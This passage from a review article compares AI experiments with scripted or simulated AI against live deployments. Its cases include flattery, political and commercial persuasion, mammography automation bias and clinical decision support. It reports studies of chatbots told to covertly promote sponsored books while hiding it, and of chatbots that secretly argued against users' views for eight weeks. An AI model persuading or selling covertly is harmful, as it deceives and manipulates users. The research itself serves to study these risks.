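| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |

All three effects had the same direction in both experiments, so the scenarios correctly predicted that flattery would make people surer they were in the right and less willing to apologise. But the scenarios overestimated the effects by different amounts, so no single correction would turn their results into the live ones. In the live chats, the effect on feeling in the right was half as large, the effect on repairing the relationship was almost two thirds smaller, and the effect on perceived quality was less than a third smaller.

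The conflicts differed as well as the replies, so this does not mean that conversation weakens flattery. People who have lived through a quarrel remember it and have usually formed an opinion about it, while people who read a scenario have only a short description and the AI's verdict. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers could ask participants to describe their own conflict, then give some of them a single reply and others a full chat.

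Cheng and colleagues checked that their flattering version of the model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. The amount of flattery in the experiment was therefore realistic, even though the researchers had produced it on purpose. The same precaution would help in any experiment with a modified model.

### From changed opinions to signatures and sales

An experiment with a live model is still unrealistic if it measures the wrong outcome. Most persuasion experiments measure opinions, but campaigns and companies usually want people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models talk to people about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive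 conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. With so few points, both estimates are very uncertain, and the second is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

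Among the individual strategies, telling people facts about the issue changed opinions the most and raised signing the least. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, but a strategy that combined all the others raised it by 23.7. The opinion changes came mainly from people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Someone who already agrees has little room to change their opinion but may still need persuading to sign. Researchers who compare scripts by measuring opinions may therefore choose the wrong one for a campaign that wants signatures.

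The advantage of AI over human persuaders extended to behaviour. In the experiment with professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants £1 and asked how much of it they wanted to donate to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers gave people another £1 four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

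Shopping is a useful test because choosing a product is already an action. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop.

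| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote the sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote the books and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

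The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change people's choices. Telling the chatbot to promote certain books raised their share of choices by 34 points, with the same screen and catalogue. As in the political experiments, what the model said seems to have mattered more than the chat format.

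The 61 percent would be a poor forecast of sales. At the end, participants could exchange their book for $1, and only 30 to 39 percent in each group kept it. So most people valued their choice at less than a dollar, and it is probably easier to sway someone's choice between two books of similar value than to make them spend money. On the other hand, people who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as the others. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 points.

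The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant, with uncertainty ranging from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1. The experiment therefore does not show that labels are useless. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a clearer effect in politics. Telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 policies tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each, while a label had little effect. The researchers chose policies on which AI had previously been persuasive, so there was more persuasion for the disclosure to reduce than on an average policy.

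### After the conversation ends

Most persuasion experiments measure the outcome within minutes. Some researchers have also contacted participants again later and found that much of the effect had faded.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| British political issues, GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% |
| American college fees, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Five weeks | 57% |
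| AI against expert persuaders, several models | Five to ten months | 14% |

In the last of these experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 points and was no longer detectable. A researcher who used a human stand-in for the AI and waited several months might have concluded that such conversations have no lasting effect, even though the AI still had a small, measurable one.

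People who use a chatbot every day could meet its arguments again before the effect of the first exposure has faded. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

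Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. In standard deviations, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, so the open conversation's effect was about 11 times as large. On either measure, a researcher who used the result of one paid conversation to forecast the effect of ordinary use would have greatly overestimated it. Both chatbots were live models, so the error would have come from the conditions of exposure, not from simulating the AI.

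An average shift of 1 point could mean that only 5 percent of people raised the policy and each moved by 20 points, in which case the chatbot was persuasive but rarely had an opportunity. It could also mean that everyone discussed the policy and moved by 1 point, in which case covert argument barely works. Counting how often each person discussed the policy would help to distinguish these cases. People who bring up a policy themselves may also hold firmer opinions about it than people whom researchers assign to discuss it.

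### How many people would take part

Chen and colleagues' 2025 framework divides persuasion into two steps. People first have to receive a message, and then they may accept it. For a whole population,

change in average opinion = share of people exposed × average effect on those exposed

Experiments that assign people to a conversation measure how much it moves those who have it, but they set the share of people who have it close to 100 percent. If the open conversation in the eight-week experiment moves people by 21 points, reaching one user in 21 would move the average by 1 point, as much as the covert chatbot moved the average of its whole group. This assumes that people who choose a conversation would respond like people who were assigned to one. They might not, since many of those who choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot may already agree with the campaign. Their opinions would then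 have little room to change, although the petition experiments suggest that such people are the easiest to move to action.

Taking exposure into account can change the comparison between AI and older methods. Chen and colleagues estimated from simulations in 2025 that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, even though the chatbot was no more persuasive once people were exposed. But they also concluded that campaigns could reach many voters much more easily by traditional means. Newer models are more persuasive, which would lower the cost per persuaded voter if the cost of reaching people stayed the same, but would not by itself make more people start a conversation.

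Researchers have much less evidence about people's willingness to take part than about persuasiveness. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most of the research relies on forced exposure and doesn't address whether people consider such outreach legitimate. David Rand, who helped show that chatbots can sway voters, calls getting people to engage at all a high bar, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

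Some participants are more willing to keep talking than this suggests. In the 2025 British experiments, people could stop after two turns and still collect their full fee, but the persuasive chats lasted seven turns on average. Once a conversation has begun, people may continue without extra pay. But these participants had already agreed to take part in a paid study, so the experiments are weak evidence of how many people would start such a conversation at home.

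Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. If campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to a superhuman persuader, Tadepalli reasons, its effects should be visible by now. The apparent absence of such effects is some evidence against very large ones, but weak evidence against small ones. A 1-point shift in a national election could decide a close result and still be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in opinion.

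A better test would offer the conversation without requiring it. Researchers could randomly select some users of an ordinary app to receive an invitation from a persuasive chatbot, and later survey all users, including those who ignored the invitation. Comparing the invited and uninvited groups would give the effect on the whole population. If the invitation alone changes nobody's opinion, dividing that effect by the share who accepted would give the effect on those who took part. Suppose that 4 percent accept and the average opinion of the invited group moves by 0.4 points. Those who accepted then moved by an average of 10 points, which looks like a typical laboratory result, but a campaign that expected 10 points across all its voters would overestimate the effect by a factor of 25. Detecting such a small average effect requires a very large sample, which helps explain why researchers usually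 pay people to have the conversation instead.

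## Medical experiments compared with trials in practice

Researchers have rarely measured how a persuasive chatbot affects everyone who could use it. Such measurements are more common in medicine, where researchers can test a new tool on large groups of patients in ordinary care. Breast screening allows the closest comparison, because researchers have studied AI there both in experiments with invented AI suggestions and in screening programmes with working systems. Radiologists in these programmes examine mammograms (breast X-rays) of women without symptoms and recall some of the women for further tests.

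### Radiologists who get a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which served to make the system credible, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

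| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating.

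The gaps between the columns are larger than the harm from a wrong suggestion. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the study did not measure how they would have done alone, and the right suggestions probably helped them. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 percent correctly without any suggestion, the wrong ones lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, not 60. A wrong rating also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. A radiologist who chooses "suspicious" instead of "highly suggestive of malignancy" has made an error, but the patient needs a biopsy either way.

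A real AI's errors can mislead readers too. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British screening programme interpret 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. The researchers had chosen the mammograms to include 14 cancers that the AI missed. On those 14 cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader finds) was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it.

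The set also included 14 mammograms of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious. Without the AI, the readers correctly cleared only 21 percent of these, so they mostly made the same mistakes as the AI. When they saw the AI's incorrect marks, they cleared 39 percent. AuntMinnie's report on the study, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, describes one such mammogram, on which the AI had marked three spots with scores of 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read it without the AI, but only two did when they saw the marks. Perhaps the low scores reassured them.

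But all the readers worked without the AI first. If they had become less inclined to recall women by the second round, that alone would have made them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Their results on the 26 cancers that the AI did find could help to test this explanation, because a general reluctance to recall would have lowered sensitivity on those too.

### Screening with a working AI

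Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

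*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The table combines these results with detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026). Specificity is the share of healthy women whom the radiologists correctly cleared.

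| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but the uncertainty range runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The trial therefore shows that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, the limit its designers had set, but not that AI lowered it.

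The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and 1.55 were interval cancers, so sensitivity is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Without AI, many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or never. The European position paper describes early detection as the more likely explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

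The German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), also found that radiologists detected more cancers with AI, at 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. This makes MASAI stronger evidence, although PRAIM is closer to everyday use.

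### How harmful errors fit with a net benefit

These programmes did better with AI even though readers do much worse when the AI is wrong. Both results can hold because Dratsch, Taib and their colleagues measured the effect of a wrong suggestion on a reader, while the trials measured the combined effect of right and wrong suggestions at the rates at which they occur in practice.

Suppose that a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 1,000 have cancer. All the rates in this example are hypothetical.

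| Women | Number | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, and the AI flags it | 800 | 600 (75%) | 720 (90%) |
| Cancer, and the AI misses it | 200 | 150 (75%) | 80 (40%) |
| Healthy, but the AI flags her | 4,000 | 400 (10%) | 800 (20%) |
| Healthy, and the AI clears her | 95,000 | 950 (1%) | 570 (0.6%) |

When the AI misses a cancer, readers' sensitivity falls by 35 percentage points, about as much as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. Yet the programme finds 800 cancers instead of 750, because the AI flags four times as many cancers as it misses. A false alarm doubles a healthy woman's chance of recall, but the number of healthy women recalled rises only from 1,350 to 1,370.

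Let *m* be the share of cancers that the AI misses, *g* the gain in readers' sensitivity when it flags a cancer, and *l* the loss when it misses one. Then

change in sensitivity = (1 − *m*)*g* − *ml*

In the example, *g* is 15 points and *l* is 35, so the AI helps as long as it misses fewer than 30 percent of cancers (15 ÷ (15 + 35)). At 20 percent, sensitivity rises by 5 points. Taib and colleagues chose a set in which the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35 percent, which would lower sensitivity by 2.5 points. The same readers, reacting in the same way to the same AI, would appear to do worse with it in the test set and better in the programme.

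The AI's real miss rate depends on which cancers are counted. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the older of two versions gave its top score to 87 percent of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45 percent of interval cancers. Suppose radiologists without AI find 740 of 1,000 cancers and the other 260 become interval cancers. The AI would then give a lower score to about 95 of the first group and 143 of the second. If a lower score counts as a miss, the AI would miss 24 percent of all the cancers, but radiologists without AI would also have missed 60 percent of those.

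A wrong all-clear from the AI can't harm a woman whose cancer the radiologist would have missed anyway. The example in the table ignores this overlap between the AI's errors and the radiologist's, so it probably exaggerates *l*. Researchers who insert errors at random would exaggerate *l* for the same reason.

The AI can also harm some women even when it has a net benefit. In the example, readers using the AI miss 70 cancers they would have found without it, and find 120 they would have missed. A trial that compares totals shows only the difference of 50. An experiment on wrong suggestions is a better way to find out why readers miss those 70 and whether a different display would help, but it can't show whether a programme should adopt the AI.

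### Reading for an experiment and reading for patients

The two kinds of study differ in more than the AI's error rate. In Dratsch's experiment, one radiologist saw a suggestion and gave a rating. In MASAI, the AI's score also determined how many radiologists read the examination. A low score for a cancer also meant that no second radiologist read it, while a high score meant that two radiologists read it and knew where to look. Neither effect can occur in an experiment with single readers, and MASAI can't show how much of the gain came from the AI's marks and how much from how it assigned second readings.

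Cancers are also far more common in test sets than in screening. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a systematic review, found cancer in 0.64 to 1.22 percent of the women in its screening data. Two thirds of Taib's 60 mammograms showed cancer, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of women with and without it. Researchers include more cancers because 60 ordinary mammograms would probably contain none.

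In the hypothetical programme, about every 500th examination would show a reader a cancer that the AI had missed, while Taib's readers saw one in about every four. Of the women the programme's AI cleared, 99.8 percent would not have cancer. Someone who had worked with it for a year might therefore look less carefully than a participant in a two-hour experiment, and the experiment would then underestimate the harm from each error. But radiologists responsible for real patients may take more care, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious.

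Gur and colleagues, in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), tested how much the setting matters when there is no AI. Nine experienced radiologists reread, in an experiment, mammograms they had already read in the clinic. Their decisions about whom to recall were significantly better in the clinic, and the radiologists differed less from one another there. The same radiologists read the same images in both settings, so easier cases or better radiologists cannot explain the difference. However, the comparison would favour the clinic if most of the cancers in the set were ones that the clinic had caught.

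Radiologists may therefore miss cancers at a different rate at work than in the laboratory. The effect of an AI may also differ, since a radiologist who concentrates less may rely more on its suggestions.

A working model's accuracy can change between settings too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored British mammograms, followed by a trial installation at 12 sites where it did not influence care. The new mammograms differed enough from the stored ones that the researchers had to readjust the score at which the AI flagged a case. Output replayed from old images may therefore not contain the errors the model will make after installation.

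Radiologists can also fail to get the benefit expected from software, as happened with computer-aided detection, an older technology that marked suspicious areas. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recalls that American clinics widely adopted it. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the benefit people had assumed. Pesapane blames both the way radiologists read alongside the software and the way researchers evaluated it. Breast screening with current AI has better evidence behind it, mainly because MASAI randomised women to the whole procedure.

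### The label on the advice and the bias in the model

Dratsch and colleagues called the effect they found automation bias, but did not test whether radiologists would follow wrong advice from a person just as readily. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say* by giving physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI.

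Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, while physicians with less expertise in X-rays did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whether or not it was labeled as coming from an AI. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment may therefore have been reacting to advice from any source. If so, a colleague's mistaken opinion could also mislead them, and a fair comparison for the AI would be a second reader whose opinion the radiologists can see.

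Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied the effect of systematic AI errors. In the study, 457 clinicians in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard AI's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, and explanations did not significantly reduce the drop.

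By the same arithmetic as in screening, the AI would still help on balance if its predictions were biased for fewer than about 28 percent of patients (4.4 ÷ 15.7). Random errors would spread the harm across all patients. But if the errors all fell on one group, such as older patients, the AI could help overall while consistently making that group's care worse.

### Failures that arise in the exchange

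A mammography AI works from the image, whereas a chatbot relies on the user's description, which may be incomplete or wrong. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how this affects medical advice. They asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios, and to decide what was wrong and whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, which they could question as much as they liked. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

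The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model, or the person using it, named at least one condition that doctors considered relevant.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at any point in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

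The second row is about 26 points lower than the first because the models often did not get the information they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people described symptoms of a bleed on the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, so a missing detail may explain part of the difference in advice.

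The figure fell by at least another 31 points between the second row and the third. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34 percent were relevant. Users then listed 1.3 conditions, of which 39 percent were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the relevant suggestions.

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people with a model, which implies that a little under half of the control group named one. People with a model did no better or worse than the control group at choosing what to do next. With each model, fewer than 44.2 percent chose correctly.

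A study with fixed output would have missed the first of these losses. Suppose the researchers had shown participants each model's recorded answer to the full scenario. The answer would have named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. If participants had passed on about half of the relevant answers, as they did after the conversations, up to 48 percent would have been right. The researchers would then have concluded that the models were about as good as a web search, although people who talked to the models did clearly worse.

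Having GPT-4o play the patients also hid the problem. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of conversations, and they struggled with different scenarios than people did. A human wizard answering in place of the AI system might have hidden the problem too, if the wizard were a trained doctor who noticed missing information and asked about it.

The experiment was also artificial because the participants had no symptoms. They were playing a part, like the volunteers who heard an invented diagnosis from a simulated physician. Real patients may leave out less, because someone with stomach pain can feel where it hurts and doesn't have to remember it from a text. But they may also be too frightened to describe their symptoms well.

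The three models, all from 2024, named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when they had the full scenario, so newer models' greater medical knowledge could add only about 5 percentage points. A larger improvement would have to come from models that ask better questions and make their main conclusion harder to overlook. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but did not know whether users would do better, which only another test with people would show.

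### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians can describe a patient better than most patients can, and some already use language models at work. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o and returns advice. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and can diagnose and prescribe.

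In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians had asked an early version of the system for advice. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Clinicians had fully adopted 25 of these recommendations, partly adopted 42 and ignored 48. They therefore followed at least some of the harmful advice 58 percent of the time, which is the closest result from ordinary care to that of an experiment in which clinicians are given wrong suggestions.

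However, harmful advice reached the final notes in 4.6 percent of all consultations, while the tool helped remove or reduce a risk in the clinician's first notes in 8 percent. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice. The comparison favours the tool, but it gives minor and serious risks equal weight. Clinicians also made poor use of the good advice, since most of the risks in their first notes remained.

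The next version checked the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians with and without it over 39,849 visits and found that those with it made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. When researchers later phoned the patients, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

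The randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. The two groups of officers were unevenly spread across the clinics, and at one clinic those with the tool saw 329 of the 353 patients. After adjustment for such differences, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range was from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

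Experts who reviewed a sample of the notes rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when officers had the tool. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the notes without acting on them, which would not help patients, so the ratings are weaker evidence of better care than they seem.

The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent of them mostly or entirely appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 percent of these cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The experts considered the officers' response justified in 28 percent. In this clinic network, underreliance was probably a bigger problem than overreliance, the opposite of what one would expect from the mammogram experiment.

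The difference may come from the conditions in which people worked. A radiologist in a reading experiment has one suggestion to consider and must give an answer. Officers in the trial had a patient in the room, consultations with a median length of 11 minutes, and the option of carrying on as before. An experiment could reproduce some of this by giving participants other work to do and letting them ignore the advice.

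Measuring the effect on patients is much harder to do in a small trial. The trial's designers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Later simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, roughly the number of women in MASAI.

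## What pooled results across studies show

A meta-analysis combines experiments that others have already run, so it can include 100,000 people, more than most research groups could recruit. It converts each experiment's result to a common scale and averages the results, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. One such scale is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If people judge 70 percent of cases correctly alone and 76 percent with an AI, and the standard deviation is 12 points, *g* is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A moderator analysis sorts the experiments by some feature, such as whether the AI was simulated, and compares the averages. But that feature is not randomly assigned, so the experiments with a simulated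 AI may also have had easier tasks or different participants, and either could explain a difference in the averages.

### Simulated and working AIs in 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well people did with the AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), a result called human augmentation. But they did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.23), so on average there was no human-AI synergy, which requires doing better than both.

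Vaccaro and colleagues also recorded whether the AI was a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers), a simpler "shallow" model or a "Wizard of Oz" system. The last label probably covers any AI with no working model behind it, including scripted verdicts with a preset accuracy, because most of the tasks were decisions, which can be simulated without a hidden person. Sixty-five of the effects came from Wizard of Oz systems and 198 from deep learning models.

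| Type of AI | Human augmentation (95% interval) | Human-AI synergy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Oz | 0.82 (0.56 to 1.09) | −0.15 (−0.64 to 0.35) |
| Deep learning model | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.75) | −0.02 (−0.27 to 0.24) |
| Shallow model | 0.58 (0.42 to 0.75) | −0.59 (−0.85 to −0.33) |

Simulated AIs seemed to help people more than working ones did, but the intervals overlap and the type of AI did not significantly moderate augmentation. Average augmentation was 0.22 higher with simulated AIs than with deep learning models, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.1 to 0.5 if the two averages are independent. Simulation may therefore make no difference to augmentation, or it may nearly double it.

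The type of AI was a significant moderator of synergy (*p* = 0.026), but this result provides little evidence about simulation. The clearest difference was between the two kinds of working model, with synergy 0.57 higher for deep learning. The average for simulated AIs falls between the averages for those two kinds and is too uncertain to distinguish from either.

### The task and the chosen accuracy

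Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the gap between shallow and deep learning models. With shallow models, people with AI did 0.58 better than people alone but 0.32 worse than the AI alone, so the AI alone did roughly 0.9 better than people alone. With deep learning models, people with AI did about 0.6 better than either alone, so people and AI were about equally good on their own. Researchers typically use shallow models on tables of numbers and deep learning on images. Across all types of AI, synergy was −1.08 for numerical data and 0.07 for images. A person can add little to an AI that is far better at the task, and may overrule it when it is right.

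Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that shows how much the task matters when the AI's accuracy stays the same. The AI was right on 73 percent of cases in both tasks below.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people more with the reviews (14 points) than with the birds (9 points), but only the bird task produced synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

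In a simulated study, the researchers choose the AI's accuracy, so they partly determine whether synergy appears. The person in the earlier example is right on 70 percent of cases when working alone. When they disagree with the AI, they switch to its answer 80 percent of the time if the AI is right and 30 percent of the time if it is wrong. If the researchers insert errors at random and set the AI's accuracy to *a*, the person's accuracy with the AI is 0.49 + 0.45*a*.

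| Preset accuracy of the AI | Person with AI | Gain over the person alone | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | +6 | +6 |
| 70% | 80.5% | +10.5 | +10.5 |
| 80% | 85% | +15 | +5 |
| 90% | 89.5% | +19.5 | −0.5 |

The person treats the advice the same way in every row. Yet researchers who set the AI's accuracy at 70 percent would report synergy, while those who set it at 90 percent would report no synergy but nearly twice as much augmentation. Real participants would probably rely more on the more accurate AI, which would change the figures, but the results would still depend on the accuracy the researchers chose.

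Researchers who make their simulated AIs somewhat better than the participants would therefore get high augmentation without much synergy, as in the Wizard-of-Oz row of the 2024 results. In those results, the simulated AIs outperformed people by roughly 0.27, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true gap could be in either direction. Errors inserted at random may also contribute to the high augmentation, because they may coincide with people's own mistakes less often than a real model's errors do. But that would raise synergy as much as augmentation, and simulated AIs did not show more synergy than deep learning models.

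The design of the experiments could also matter. Augmentation was 0.74 when the same people worked with and without the AI, and 0.52 when researchers compared separate groups. That gap is as large as the one between simulated AIs and deep learning models. If simulated studies more often tested the same people twice, that would explain part of their apparent advantage. Small experiments also tended to report more augmentation, which may mean that small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues made their data public, so other researchers could compare simulated and working AIs within the same kind of task and design. But with only 65 simulated effects, most of the groups would be very small.

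### Generative AI without the simulations

In October 2026, the same three researchers published a new meta-analysis that covers only generative AI and leaves out Wizard-of-Oz studies. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents did most of the work. They followed citations, screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the results from 420 of them. The new analysis did not require experiments to test the AI alone, and only 54 did, so the figure for synergy comes from a small part of the data.

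| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Simulated, shallow and deep learning | Generative AI only, none simulated |
| Effects for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effects for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Human augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Human-AI synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| When the AI gave explanations | No significant difference | More augmentation (*p* = 0.002) |

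On average, AI still helped people, but people with AI still did worse than the better of the two alone. Both averages are slightly lower than before, but chance could explain either change. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments from the new analysis, synergy rose to −0.20, slightly above the 2024 figure.

Simulated studies supplied only 18 percent of the effects in the 2024 analysis. Removing them would lower augmentation from 0.64 to about 0.60 and synergy from −0.23 to about −0.25, if every effect counted equally. The older averages therefore mostly describe working models. Their agreement with the newer averages mainly shows that the pattern held as research moved from classifiers to generative AI, not that the simulated studies were right.

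Some of the drop in augmentation may also come from measuring gains in standard deviations, as *g* does. A live model gives different replies to different people, which can spread out their scores. A gain of 6 points is a *g* of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 12 points, but 0.4 if it is 15.

### Why explanations seemed to start helping

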